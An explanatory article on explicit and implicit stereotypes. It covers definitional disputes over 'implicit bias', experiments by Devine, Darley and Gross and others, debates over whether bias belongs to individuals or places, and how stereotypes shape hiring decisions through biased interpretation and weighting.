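# Explicit and implicit stereotypes, and why implicit bias is harder to detect and control

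## What explicit and implicit stereotypes are

A stereotype is a mental link between a social group and a trait, such as women and caring, or professors and absent-mindedness. A person can hold a stereotype without believing it. Someone who grew up hearing that women are bad at mathematics carries the link even if they think it is false. A stereotype is explicit when the person knows they hold it and could report it if willing. It is implicit when it affects the person's judgment even though they do not report it, or they misjudge its influence. Psychologists began to measure explicit stereotypes in the 1930s, and the term "implicit stereotype" dates from 1993. Researchers have since used "implicit" in several senses, so a popular claim like "implicit bias is unconscious" can be true by definition in one article and doubtful in the next.

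Prejudice is a negative feeling towards a group, and discrimination is worse treatment of people because of their group. Psychologists class prejudice as an attitude, meaning a like or dislike. Kurdi and Banaji's introduction to the field, *Implicit social cognition*, uses survey questions to show how an attitude differs from a stereotype. Asking how warmly someone feels towards African Americans reveals an attitude, while asking whether men make better surgeons than women reveals a stereotype. An attitude ranges from good to bad, but a stereotype can combine good and bad traits. Greenwald and Banaji (1995), in *Implicit Social Cognition*, give the example of cheerleaders, whom people expect to be attractive and unintelligent.

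Stereotypes can therefore do harm without any dislike. In experiments that began in 1968, readers rated the same essay lower when it carried a woman's name. Yet other studies found that people felt, if anything, more positively about women than about men, so Greenwald and Banaji put the low ratings down to a stereotype that links men with achievement. (A 1989 review found the essay effect weak on average, though they held that it stood up in the experiments closest to the original design.)

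A manager is choosing between two applicants for one job. David has more work experience, and Laura has more education. The manager sincerely thinks that women and men suit the work equally well, and he hires David. He resembles Frank, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015), who believes in equality at work but still distrusts feedback from female colleagues. The applicants' first names are social category cues, meaning they signal a person's group, as faces, accents and dialects also do. Perhaps the names made no difference and the manager simply values experience. Perhaps he privately expects women to leave sooner, in which case his stereotype is explicit even if he hides it. Or perhaps Laura's name counted against her without his knowing it. An outsider can't tell from the hire alone which of these happened.

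### From trait checklists to traces of experience

Early researchers did not worry much about hidden stereotypes, because people were so ready to state theirs. In 1933 Daniel Katz and Kenneth Braly gave Princeton undergraduates a list of traits and asked them to pick the ones that fitted various racial and ethnic groups. Kurdi and Banaji recount that the students, without reluctance, called Germans stolid and industrious, Italians artistic and dirty, and Jews sly and shrewd. The checklist is a direct measure, which asks people what they think or feel about a group. It works only if people know what they think and feel and are willing to report it.

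By the middle of the twentieth century, Americans were reporting fewer openly negative views about race and gender, and psychologists began to question how much of this was a real change in views and how much was unwillingness to admit them. In 1980, Faye Crosby and two colleagues reviewed experiments that had hidden their purpose from participants, and concluded that anti-Black sentiment was much more common among White Americans than surveys suggested. People who deliberately hid their views in surveys would produce the same pattern, so the review was not evidence that people were unaware of their own bias.

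The idea that stereotypes can operate without awareness came from research on memory. In 1979 Lawrence Weiskrantz and Elizabeth Warrington sounded a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eyes of two patients with amnesia. Both patients learned to shut their eyes at the tone and still did so a day later, but neither could say what the apparatus was for, even ten minutes after using it. Memory researchers named this kind of learning "implicit memory" in 1985. Mahzarin Banaji and two colleagues applied the word "implicit" to stereotypes in 1993, after they unobtrusively exposed people to the idea of dependence in an experiment. The participants then judged a woman, but not a man, to be more dependent.

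Two years later Greenwald and Banaji gave the definition that most later work starts from. They found that standard definitions of a stereotype, from Katz and Braly's "fixed impression" to later, more neutral ones, generally left open whether stereotypes operate consciously. They defined implicit stereotypes as "introspectively unidentified (or inaccurately identified) traces of past experience" that lead people to attribute qualities to members of a group. A trace is unidentified if people do not find it when they look inward, and inaccurately identified if they notice it but mistake it for something else.

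Four experiments by Greenwald and Banaji, with 186 participants, illustrate the bracketed words. Participants read a list of names, and a day later they judged which names on a new list belonged to famous people. Earlier work had found that people often mistake an unknown name from the day before for a famous one because it feels familiar. Greenwald and Banaji used equal numbers of male and female names, and participants made this mistake more often with the men's names. Participants could feel that a name was familiar, but in Greenwald and Banaji's interpretation, they did not know where the feeling came from, or that a stereotype about men and achievement had helped turn it into a judgment of fame.

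### Three meanings of "implicit"

A footnote in the same 1995 article lists six overlapping contrasts that "implicit" and "explicit" can stand for. Much of the later confusion arises because "implicit" can mean indirectly measured, automatic or unconscious.

"Indirectly measured" describes the instrument, which infers associations from performance, such as the speed of a response. Psychologists often call such an instrument an "implicit measure". The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a timed sorting task. By 2017 Greenwald and Banaji, in *The Implicit Revolution*, had settled on this sense, though they admitted that they sometimes lapsed into the older one. Their reason was that direct and indirect measures both pick up a mixture of conscious and unconscious processes. An American student asked directly who the first president was answers "George Washington" without being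 able to describe any search for the name. An indirect measure can also pick up conscious thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical survey that asks what people think of someone named Darnell. They give a considered opinion, and the researcher infers from it their attitude to race, which the survey never mentioned. So whether a measure is direct or indirect does not show what the person was aware of.

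The psychologist John Bargh pointed out in 1994 that the word "automatic" covers four features of an influence: a person may be unaware of it, may not intend it, may exert no effort, and may find it hard to control. Each feature can occur without the others.

Suppose that as the manager reads Laura's application, the thought that she will soon want children comes to him unprompted. It embarrasses him, and it comes back when he pushes it away. If the thought lowers his rating of Laura and he can tell that it does, the influence is unintended, effortless and hard to control, but he is fully aware of it. If he instead spends a week comparing the two applications line by line, this takes effort, but he may still fail to see that Laura's name made her degree look less relevant.

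"Unconscious" describes what the person is aware of, and it is the sense most of the public has adopted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the field to two origins, which is partly why all three senses are still in use. One group of psychologists started from the contrast between automatic and controlled thinking. They wanted to capture reactions before people could edit them, and whether people were aware of those reactions was a secondary concern. Greenwald and Banaji started from research on amnesia, in which lack of awareness was central.

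### What a person can be unaware of

A stereotype can be "unconscious" in different senses, since people can be unaware of its source, its content, or its influence on the decision they are making.

The manager may not know whether he got his picture of working mothers from his parents, from television or from one colleague who resigned. But he would probably be just as vague about the origin of opinions he states every day, so not knowing the source does little to distinguish implicit stereotypes from explicit ones. It would be more remarkable if he were unaware of the content, so that he associated women with low commitment but couldn't find that association if he looked for it. He may instead be unaware only of its influence. In that case he knows the association is there, dislikes it and believes he has set it aside, while it still tips his choice towards David.

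According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bertram Gawronski and colleagues argued in 2006 that people typically know the content of the biases that indirect measures detect, but are unaware of their source and effects. Later evidence for the claim about content includes the finding that people can predict their own Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores fairly well. If Gawronski and colleagues are right, the popular idea of a hidden attitude that only a test can reveal is mostly wrong, and the risk for a well-meaning employer is that a stereotype he knows quite well will influence him without his noticing.

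### The 2022 definition and the dispute over it

*Implicit Bias ≠ Bias on Implicit Measures* (Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, 2022) defines bias as an effect of social category cues on behaviour. The bias is explicit if the person is aware of this effect and implicit if they are not. To call a manager's hiring choice implicit bias, one has to show that the applicants' gender affected the choice and that the manager was unaware of the effect.

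Showing that gender affected the manager's decision takes more than a single hire; it requires a comparison in which the applicants' names are swapped and everything else stays the same. If the manager would then have hired the applicant with more education, because that applicant was now David, gender made the difference. It is harder to show that he was unaware of the effect, because he might know about it and deny it. Gawronski and colleagues suggest studying people who badly want to be fair and have the time and ability to correct themselves. If the effect persists even in them, the most likely explanation is that they are unaware of it. This inference works by ruling out other explanations, so it depends on good evidence that those people were motivated and able to correct themselves.

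The definition does not treat implicit bias as a thing inside people that makes them act unfairly, because that explanation would be circular. One would infer the bias from the manager's hiring and then use the bias to explain the hiring. The definition also does not require an error. Calling a judgment about a group inaccurate requires a population to compare it with, such as the women in this firm, this city or this country, and Gawronski and colleagues see no principled way to choose one. The definition does not require harm either, so giving different directions to someone in a wheelchair counts as bias, though few people would object to it.

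If the firm demanded ten years of unbroken employment, the rule might exclude more women than men even if nobody ever saw a name. American labour law calls this disparate impact. It falls outside the definition because it can happen without a social category cue influencing anyone. A score on the IAT also falls outside the definition, because most people who take the test notice themselves slowing down on the pairings that go against the stereotype, so they are aware of the effect while it happens.

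Other researchers had preferred a wider definition. Jan De Houwer proposed in 2019 that any one of Bargh's four features should be enough to make a bias implicit. IAT scores would then again count as measures of implicit bias, but the definition would also group the manager who winces at his own thought with the manager who suspects nothing. Gawronski and colleagues object that the two probably need different remedies, because the first needs a way to resist an influence he already sees, while the second has yet to discover that it exists.

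The journal printed eleven commentaries, and nine of them agreed that implicit bias, meaning unconscious bias, is not the same as bias on an implicit measure. Corneille and Béna (2022), in *The "implicit bias" wording is a relic*, also agreed but wanted to drop the word "implicit" altogether. They easily found recent definitions that conflict. One group of researchers defined implicit bias as the unconscious influence of attitudes, which leaves out stereotypes that carry no dislike. Another defined "implicit prejudice" in almost the same words, but accepted a lack of intention in place of a lack of awareness. A third counted bias as implicit if people were unaware of the attitude, its impact or its origin. Corneille and Béna doubted that the field would ever agree, and proposed the term "unconscious social categorization effect" instead.

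In their reply, *Reflections on the Difference Between Implicit Bias and Bias on Implicit Measures*, Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick concede the main point and advise researchers to write "unconscious" when they mean unconscious and "unintentional" when they mean unintentional. They reject the proposed replacement because categorising someone is a mental process that might explain an effect, and they want a name for the effect alone. A cue such as skin tone can also influence people independently of the group in which they place the person. The unawareness they have in mind is of the link between a cue and a decision. An employer normally sees that an applicant has a woman's name and knows that he is making a hiring decision, but he may not notice that the name affects the decision.

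The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected from the other side in *Implicit Bias ≠ Unconscious Bias*, a post on the blog Replication Index that appeared in November 2022, after the reply. He sees no credible evidence that people act on prejudice without being aware of it. In his view, the studies that came closest to showing this, which flashed words or faces too briefly for people to notice, lost credibility when psychologists found that many such results would not replicate. He argues that a definition requiring unawareness therefore makes thirty years of research irrelevant to implicit bias. He would define implicit bias as the way information about groups that comes to mind automatically affects behaviour, since that is what the researchers had been studying.

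Schimmack also criticized a study that the reply had used to argue that unconscious effects matter. Joshua Correll and colleagues had shown 58 White undergraduates pictures of Black and White men, each holding a gun or a harmless object, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. The students answered quickly, then again with no time limit. Even without the limit, they shot 28% of the unarmed Black men and 25% of the unarmed White men. Gawronski and colleagues took the uncorrected errors as a sign that race had altered what the students saw. But each picture disappeared after 175 milliseconds, according to Replication Index, so some students had to guess what the man was holding, however long they had to answer. Someone who guesses may knowingly rely on a stereotype. The study is therefore weak evidence of unconscious bias, especially since the difference was only three percentage points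 and Schimmack knew of no attempt to repeat the study.

The two sides disagree less about the evidence than their titles suggest. Gawronski and colleagues acknowledge that very few studies point to unconscious effects, and they call it premature to claim that such effects contribute to social disparities. They conclude that researchers should finally study the matter, while Schimmack would rather spend the money on measuring racial bias in real settings. His definition fits the existing research better, but ordinary readers take "implicit" to mean "unconscious", which is how the Merriam-Webster dictionary defines implicit bias, so anyone who adopts his definition has to keep correcting them. The 2022 definition keeps the everyday meaning but carries a heavy burden of proof. Studies that link IAT scores to behaviour, for instance, have rarely checked whether the participants knew what was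 influencing them.

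## How a stereotype can come to mind in someone who rejects it

A manager who thinks women and men suit the work equally well may still have learned stereotypes about working mothers as a boy. Children learn stereotypes before they are old enough to question them, and Devine (1989), in *Stereotypes and Prejudice*, built an influential theory on this early learning. Each time someone thinks of a group and a trait together, the link between them gets stronger, until thinking of the group is enough to bring the trait to mind, which psychologists call activation. If the person later decides that the stereotype is false, the old link remains alongside the new belief, which the person has practiced far less.

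A stereotype can be activated in people who reject it, and it can be activated without affecting their judgment. The thought that Laura will soon leave might occur to the manager without lowering his rating of her. Many earlier theorists had blurred the distinctions between activating a stereotype, believing it and using it. They reasoned that since everyone learns their society's stereotypes growing up, nobody can avoid prejudice.

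Devine took her model of the conflict between old links and new beliefs from research on word recognition. In a 1977 experiment by J. H. Neely, participants saw one word and then decided whether a second string of letters was also a word. Neely told them to expect the name of a bird after "body". When the second word came a quarter of a second later, "body" still helped them recognise "arm". After two seconds, the instruction had taken effect, and they were faster to recognise "sparrow" and slower to recognise "arm". Devine proposed that in people who reject a stereotype, the old link likewise acts at once, while the belief that opposes it needs time and attention.

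### Devine's three studies

Devine first tested whether prejudiced and unprejudiced people know the same stereotype. She asked 40 White students to write down the cultural stereotype of Black people, whether or not they believed it. They then anonymously filled in the Modern Racism Scale, a seven-item questionnaire on attitudes to Black people, and Devine split them into two halves at the median score. The more and less prejudiced halves had written much the same things. Every student mentioned aggressiveness or crime, and two judges who read the lists could not reliably tell which half a list came from.

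For the second study, she recruited White students who had scored in the top or bottom third on the same scale. She wanted to see how the stereotype would affect their responses when they had no chance to censor it. In the main part, 78 students watched a screen for flashes and pressed a button to show whether each one appeared left or right of a central dot. Each flash was a word, shown away from the centre of vision for 80 milliseconds and then covered by a jumble of letters. For some students, 80 of the 100 words related to Black people or the stereotype of them, and for the others only 20 did.

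The students then read about a man called Donald, whose behaviour was ambiguous and whose race was not given. For example, he refuses to pay his rent until his landlord repaints the apartment. Students who had seen more of the stereotype words rated him as more hostile than the other students did (7.52 against 6.87 on a scale from 0 to 10). The two groups' ratings on traits unrelated to hostility, such as "boring", hardly differed. Devine had left words directly related to hostility out of the lists, so she concluded that the other words had activated the whole stereotype, including hostility.

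The students seem to have been unaware of the words. When Devine asked 12 others to guess each word as it appeared, they got 20 of 1,200 right, and another 32 did no better than chance at picking out the words afterwards. The experiment shows what a stereotype can do when people have no chance to guard against it. That differs from a manager failing to notice the influence of a name on an application, because the manager can normally see the name.

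Devine found no significant difference between high- and low-prejudice students, and concluded that activation is "equally strong and equally inescapable" for both. The evidence for this is weak. She used two versions of the word list, which left only about ten students for each combination of prejudice level, list and number of stereotype words. With one list, the effect was slightly reversed among low-prejudice students.

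In the third study, 67 White students had ten minutes to anonymously list all their thoughts about Black Americans. This time the groups differed, with hostility or violence coming up in 60% of the lists by high-prejudice students and 9% of those by low-prejudice students. The low-prejudice students mostly wrote statements of belief, such as that Black and White people are equal. Devine inferred that the stereotype had come to mind for them too, and that they had suppressed and replaced it. She may be right, but a student who never thought of the stereotype would have written the same list.

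Devine's theory also challenged the view of Faye Crosby and her colleagues, who in 1980 had treated people's unguarded responses as more trustworthy than their considered ones. An unguarded response is a poor test of prejudice if it can come from a stereotype that a person knows but does not believe. Devine objected that the older view did not allow for people changing their minds.

### Naming the group without the traits

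Devine's lists contained labels for the group and words such as "lazy", "welfare" and "ghetto". Students given the longer set of these words saw each one six or seven times. Unlike Laura's application, which supplies only a name, the lists already supplied many of the traits, so the experiment could not show that the group alone brings them to mind.

Lepore and Brown (1997), in *Category and stereotype activation*, tested the effects of the category and the stereotype separately. Like Devine, they found that people high and low in prejudice knew the same stereotype. In an experiment with 51 participants, they then used hidden words that referred only to the category of Black people. High-prejudice participants who were shown these words formed a more negative and less positive impression of the person they were judging than those who weren't. Low-prejudice participants tended in the opposite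 direction. When Lepore and Brown added the content of the stereotype in a further experiment with 45 people, both groups gave more negative ratings, much as in Devine's study.

So people who know the same stereotype may differ in how readily the group alone brings it to mind. Someone who rejects the stereotype is still vulnerable once something else, such as a colleague's remark about maternity leave, has brought up its content. These experiments were small, though, and Ulrich Schimmack's doubts about studies with hidden words apply to them as much as to Devine's.

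Later researchers also questioned whether stereotype activation is unavoidable. Moskowitz, Gollwitzer and colleagues (1999) proposed that a long-standing commitment to equality can block a stereotype before it reaches awareness, without any effort at the time. Jones and Fazio, in *Person Categorization and Automatic Stereotyping Effects on Object Identification*, showed that activation depends largely on how people categorise the person they see. In one experiment, they made race more or less noticeable by showing Black women among either White women or Black men. Conditions that encouraged participants to categorise by race consistently produced automatic racial stereotyping, while conditions that encouraged some other grouping could eliminate it. If the same is true of gender, a manager who thinks of Laura mainly as an engineer may never have the thought about children.

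### Links or beliefs

Psychologists disagree about how the mind stores a stereotype. On an associative account, a stereotype is a bare link between two concepts, like the one between salt and pepper. The link contains no claim about how the concepts are related, so it can't be true or false. On a propositional account, the mind stores a relation, such as "women leave jobs sooner than men", which a person can accept or reject. Denying a stereotype should therefore help to get rid of it if the mind stores relations, but if the mind stores bare links, telling oneself that "women are not uncommitted" still pairs women with lack of commitment.

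Some theories combine associative and propositional processes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two in which associations produce a spontaneous reaction and a propositional process then checks whether that reaction fits what the person believes. On these theories, indirect measures mainly capture the reaction, and direct measures capture the result of the check.

An experimenter can separate the accounts by keeping the pairing the same and changing the relation. For example, half the participants could read that a fictional man is a thief, and the other half that he is not. Both groups would see his name next to "thief" equally often. If an indirect measure then shows the same reaction in both groups, the reaction reflects the pairing. A difference would show that the sentence's meaning affected the reaction. The encyclopedia cites work from 2008 in which people formed equivalent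 reactions from a piece of information and from its negation. This favours the account based on bare links, but researchers still debate such findings.

Melnikoff and Kurdi (2025), in *Model-based algorithms shape automatic evaluative processing*, examined the related question of whether automatic reactions can draw on an understanding of what leads to what. They give the example of a driver who always takes the first motorway exit because it has the cheapest petrol station. She then hears that the station at the second exit is now cheaper. If her preference rests on a mental map of causes, it switches immediately. If it rests only on how well each exit has served her in the past, she will keep favouring the first until she learns otherwise from experience. In the standard theory, deliberate thought uses the map and automatic reactions use the record of past rewards.

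The best evidence for that division came from experiments with fictional social groups. Choosing one group led to a shape that earned points, while choosing the other led to a different shape that lost them. The researchers then swapped the outcomes of the two shapes. Most participants could work out which group would now earn them points, but their scores on the Implicit Association Test (IAT) did not change. Melnikoff and Kurdi repeated the procedure with 751 people and added some questions. Participants had come to see the first group as morally better, and the swap did not change that opinion or the preference they gave on reflection. The unchanged IAT scores were therefore not evidence of a crude automatic system, since careful thought led to the same preference.

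For their next experiment they replaced the groups with pinecones and seeds, which people don't see as moral or immoral. The 989 participants used these to fuel a machine that gave a piglet either food or water, one of which made it grow. After 20 rounds, some participants learned that food and water had swapped effects, and others learned that the prize would now go to the smallest pig. Neither group used the fuels again before taking the IAT, yet their average preference for the fuel that had originally helped the piglet grow was 0.21 or 0.22, compared with 0.38 among people who had learned of no change. A third experiment used another indirect measure, and the preference fell from 0.21 to 0.03. The preference that people reported on reflection only weakened.

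The result undermines the view that the mind has a crude automatic system alongside a careful, deliberate one, at least for new preferences. It doesn't settle what the mind stores, because a chain of simple associations from pinecones to food to a fat pig might have the same effect. It also doesn't show that a stereotype would change as easily, since the participants had known about the pinecones for only 20 rounds, while the manager has been hearing about working mothers all his life.

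### Biased people or biased places

All these theories locate the stereotype in the individual. In *The Bias of Crowds* (2017), B. Keith Payne, Heidi Vuletich and Kristjen Lundberg argued instead that scores on indirect measures reflect people's surroundings more than their lasting attitudes. (They call these scores "implicit bias", so their argument does not depend on what anyone is aware of.) On this view, a score shows how easily a social group brings an idea to mind at the moment of testing. Segregated neighbourhoods and crime reports repeatedly expose residents to the same reminders. The average score for a place stays stable, even though each person's score changes with the day's events.

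Their best evidence comes from an experiment on 18 university campuses, which tested nine ways to reduce racial bias. All nine lowered IAT scores at first, but none had an effect at a later test. Psychologists took this to mean that personal attitudes had returned to their earlier levels. But a reanalysis of the 4,842 participants, *Stability and Change in Implicit Bias*, showed that the campus averages had returned to their earlier levels, while individuals had not returned to their own earlier scores. In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) put the correlation between the first and second test at .72 for campuses and .25 for individuals, where 1 would mean a perfect match and 0 no relation.

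Average implicit bias in a region also correlates with the region's history. Galvan and Payne (2024), in *Implicit Bias as a Cognitive Manifestation of Systemic Racism*, report that where more of the population was enslaved before abolition, White residents today show more pro-White bias and Black residents show less. Payne's slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, give correlations of .37 across counties and .64 across states. Present-day poverty, segregation and social mobility statistically account for part of the link. Primbs and Calanchini (2025) note that racial bias is higher in areas that had "sundown towns", which barred Black people after dark, but lower in regions where the Ku Klux Klan was stronger. The Klan finding needs some further explanation if past racism shapes present associations.

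Connor and Evers replied in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* (2020) that a poor measure of personal attitudes would give the same pattern of unstable individual scores and stable group averages. If a rugby team and a ballet class were weighed twice on a bathroom scale that was wrong by several kilos, at random, each time, individuals would change places within each group, but the rugby players would be heavier on average both times. This wouldn't show that weight is a property of the group rather than its members. The campuses had about 270 participants each on average, enough to shrink the random error in a campus's average score roughly sixteenfold.

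Connor and Evers also found that average IAT scores differ slightly by day of the week, with the highest on Sundays and the lowest on Fridays. This pattern was stable, with a correlation of .95, but the weekday explained only 0.01% of the variation in individual scores. They thought it absurd to conclude that bias is a property of weekdays. Payne and colleagues disagreed, since it would be worth knowing if discrimination rose every Sunday. They also said that their critics had merely restated the model they were criticizing, because both sides agree that averaging removes noise and reveals real differences between groups. They argued that it makes sense to call a film scary if its audience leaves frightened, even though the fear is in the people.

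The film comparison holds only if the setting creates the bias, which the critics dispute. Film audiences are not usually frightened before they go in, but students may already be biased when they arrive on campus. Stable average scores can't show whether a place makes people biased or biased people gather there. It would help to change the surroundings and see whether scores change too. Payne and colleagues had suggested that a Confederate monument on the way to class might keep scores high, but *Removing Confederate monuments did not measurably change racial bias, study finds* (Dolan, 2026) reports that neither the presence of such monuments nor their removal made a measurable difference. This is stronger evidence against the example than against the theory, because the poverty and segregation around a monument remain after it is removed.

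Research on cities gives the theory better support. *Implicit racial biases are lower in more populous more diverse and less segregated US cities* uses IAT scores from 2.7 million people over a decade. In the short run, changes in a city's social environment came before changes in its average score, as one would expect if surroundings shape associations. Over longer periods, each seemed to influence the other.

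Low bias is not necessarily easy to change. Andrew Stier, in *Implicit biases change more slowly in larger cities*, analysed 14 million tests taken over 14 years and ran an experiment with 1,150 people. They took the test before and after reading a story in which they faced a crisis, such as homelessness or a terminal illness, and someone from a group they were biased against helped them. The Santa Fe Institute's *Implicit biases are harder to change in big cities than in small* reports that the story lowered scores everywhere. In small cities, of around 150,000 people, the effect lasted until the study ended nine days later, but in large ones it faded within a day. Stier's explanation is partly that people in big cities meet members of other groups so often that one more encounter has little effect. He calls the study "the first strong proof of how contextual biases are". That claim is too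 strong, because nobody assigned the participants to their cities, and those who live in large ones may differ in other ways. Still, random measurement error alone would not make the effect fade faster in large cities than in small ones.

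## How a stereotype shapes a decision without being noticed

If a manager thought "she will soon have children, so I won't hire her", he could notice the stereotype and object to it. Stereotypes can also affect how he uses evidence. Gawronski, Ledgerwood and Eastwick, in *Implicit Bias and Anti-Discrimination Policy*, describe two ways this happens. In biased interpretation, people understand the same ambiguous behaviour differently depending on the group of the person who does it. In biased weighting, they give the most importance to whichever strength their preferred candidate has. In both cases, a first reaction to someone's group affects how people use whatever else they learn about that person. The manager can then defend his decision without mentioning gender, and he may sincerely believe the defence.

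### Reading the same behaviour differently

In an example from Gawronski and colleagues, a manager plans to promote whoever is most assertive. Two employees, Mark and Maria, both get angry with a colleague who missed a deadline. The manager thinks Mark was being assertive and Maria was being volatile, so he promotes Mark. He applied a sensible criterion to both employees, but bias had already affected how he interpreted their anger. People rarely correct for this because they tend to assume their impressions are a direct record of what happened.

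In 2003 Kurt Hugenberg and Galen Bodenhausen looked for the same effect in how people read faces. Participants watched short clips of computer-generated faces that changed from a smile to a frown or the reverse, and pressed a key when they first saw hostility or stopped seeing it. Each Black face had a White counterpart that differed only in skin colour and hairstyle. Gawronski and colleagues report that participants saw hostility earlier and for longer on the Black faces. The experiment did not test whether participants noticed that race was affecting them, so Gawronski and colleagues consider it premature to call the result implicit bias.

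Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, found that information beyond a person's appearance can lead others to judge that person less fairly. They asked 70 Princeton undergraduates to act as teachers and assess a nine-year-old girl called Hannah from a videotape. Some students saw her in a bare, fenced schoolyard in a run-down area, and learned that her father was a meat packer and her mother a seamstress. Others saw her in a tree-lined park near large suburban houses, and learned that her parents were a lawyer and a writer.

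Half the students in each of these groups rated Hannah's ability straight away. The other half first watched her answer 25 test questions, on a tape that was the same for everyone. Darley and Gross had scripted her performance to be inconsistent. She got some easy and some difficult questions right, missed others of both kinds, and was sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted.

Students who had seen only Hannah's background were cautious. They placed her close to her actual school year, the fourth grade, whether she seemed rich or poor. On a mathematics scale where 4 stands for the start of fourth grade, they rated the richer Hannah 4.03 and the poorer one 3.85. They also ticked "insufficient information" for 43% of the items on a further list of traits and skills, compared with 22% among students who had also seen the test. Students who had seen both rated the richer Hannah 4.10 in mathematics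 and the poorer one 3.04, a difference of about a year of schooling. Ten more students, who saw the test but learned nothing about her parents, placed her roughly halfway between, at 3.5.

Darley and Gross concluded that the students had treated Hannah's background as a hypothesis and then looked for evidence to confirm it. Students who expected her to do well estimated that she had answered 94% of the easy questions correctly, while the others estimated 79%. Those with high expectations also thought the test was harder, which made her mistakes more excusable. One student wrote that the poorer Hannah had "difficulty accepting new information", and another credited the richer Hannah with the "ability to apply what she knows to unfamiliar problems". Yet the students rated social class as a rather poor guide to a child's ability, and those who had seen the test rated it no higher than the rest,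 so they seem to have believed that they were judging her by the test.

The two groups of students moved further apart in their judgments after seeing the test. This is hard to explain as sound reasoning from the fact that children from richer families get better results on average. A person who uses social class as a clue should rely on it most when they have no other information, so seeing the test should have brought the groups' judgments closer together.

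Darley and Gross also considered whether the students who saw no test had formed the same opinions but kept quiet because they had nothing to justify them with. If so, the test only gave the students who saw it an excuse to express an opinion they already had. The students gave their ratings anonymously and sealed them in envelopes, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. Each of the four main groups had only 15 students, and in 1995 Reuben Baron and two colleagues reported that they had failed to replicate the result.

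The example of Mark and Maria also rests on uncertain evidence. In 2008 Victoria Brescoll and Eric Luis Uhlmann published experiments in which people gave angry women less status than angry men. Uhlmann later helped repeat the work with more than 11,000 participants from over 20 countries. Anger made people seem more assertive but less competent and likeable, and this time the effects were similar for women and men. The replication team suggested that attitudes to gender might have changed since the original experiments. Biased interpretation may still be a real mechanism, even if some of its best-known examples no longer hold.

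### Changing what counts

The manager choosing between David and Laura can see correctly that David has more experience and Laura has more education, and only has to decide which matters more. Often there is no correct answer, and many employers don't decide before they read the applications.

Suppose researchers show 200 managers the same two applications but swap the names for half of them, and chance decides which version each manager sees. The numbers in this table are invented:

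| | David has more | Laura has more | Managers who hire David | Reason they give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | experience | education | 60 of 100 | Experience matters most |
| Version 2 | education | experience | 60 of 100 | Education matters most |

Each manager who hired David gave a sensible reason. But if the names had made no difference, about 60 managers in each version would have chosen the applicant with more experience. In version 2 that applicant was Laura, and only 40 managers chose her. The managers were split into two groups at random, so the groups should not differ much in how they value experience and education. Some managers probably preferred David and then gave most weight to whichever he had more of.

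The table gives a minimum for how many did so. If 60 managers in every 100 would hire David for his experience, and 60 would hire him for his education, then at least 20 would hire him either way. Nobody else can tell which managers these are, and they may not know themselves, because each saw only one version. To discover his own bias, a manager would have to imagine the applications with the names swapped and predict honestly what he would have done.

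In one experiment in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias* (Norton, Vandello and Darley, 2004), participants chose between a man and a woman for a job, and the researchers varied which of them had more education and which had more work experience. According to Gawronski and colleagues, participants preferred the man in both versions, and cited whichever qualification he had more of as the most important. Norton and colleagues argue that casuistry, or clever reasoning in defence of a conclusion one has already reached, lets people use someone's group in a decision while appearing unbiased, both to others and to themselves. Their six studies covered hiring and college admissions, and both gender and race. Some concerned preferences for the participants' own group and others concerned preferences for a different group, so people who weigh qualifications in a biased way do not always favour their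 own group.

In 2005 Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen separated bias in how people weigh qualifications from bias in how they interpret them. Participants in one experiment considered a man and a woman for the job of police chief. The applicants' gender changed how much participants thought toughness and communication skills mattered in a police chief, and the changes favoured the man. It did not change how tough or how good at communicating they thought the applicants were. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning the applicants' gender, the discrimination disappeared. This suggests that the shifting criteria helped to cause the biased choice. If they had only been an excuse made up afterwards, committing to criteria beforehand would not have removed the discrimination.

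Participants who considered themselves more objective showed more bias. In further experiments, published in 2007, Uhlmann and Cohen led some participants to feel objective before they judged the applicants, and those participants relied more on their sexist beliefs. This suggests that the correlation doesn't arise only because biased people are especially keen to describe themselves as objective. Feeling objective may encourage people to trust whatever comes to mind.

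In 2020, Uhlmann and a different group of colleagues repeated the police chief experiments with a much larger sample. Participants again adjusted the criteria to suit the applicant they preferred and discriminated more when led to feel objective, but this time they discriminated against men. Those who strongly rejected sexism were especially likely to choose the woman. Other scientists who tried to predict the results from the study's materials had expected the original bias against women.

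The replication supported the mechanism more strongly than it supported the original conclusion about women. Biased weighting can serve any preference, including a wish to see more women in a job that men have dominated. If people in a swapped-names experiment favour one group, the names influenced them, but a stereotype may not have been the reason.

Asking people to explain their decisions does little to expose biased weighting. In 1986 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Batson v. Kentucky* that lawyers may not reject potential jurors because of race. Courts now commonly ask lawyers to justify rejections that look suspicious. Samuel Sommers and Michael Norton ran jury selection experiments with advanced law students and practising attorneys. Gawronski and colleagues report that race influenced which jurors the participants rejected, although none of the reasons participants gave concerned race.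 Almost every juror has some trait that a lawyer could plausibly object to, so a judge who examines one rejection at a time will usually hear an acceptable reason.

### Why bias appears in the unclear cases

John Dovidio and Samuel Gaertner developed a theory, called aversive racism, about when people who believe in equality will discriminate. It concerns White people who sincerely support racial equality and think of themselves as unprejudiced, but who also have negative feelings about Black people. Because they want to see themselves as fair, they avoid discriminating when it would be obvious to others or to themselves. They are more likely to discriminate when they can give another reason for the decision.

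Dovidio and Gaertner asked White participants to evaluate candidates for a position. The participants learned each candidate's race from a small detail, such as membership of the Black Student Union or of a mostly White fraternity. They did not discriminate against Black candidates whose qualifications were clearly strong or clearly weak. But when the qualifications could justify either decision, they recommended Black candidates less often than equally qualified White candidates.

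The researchers collected responses in 1988–89 and again in 1998–99. Over that decade, White participants' self-reported prejudice fell, but the discrimination in ambiguous cases persisted. A survey of attitudes alone would have missed this discrimination.

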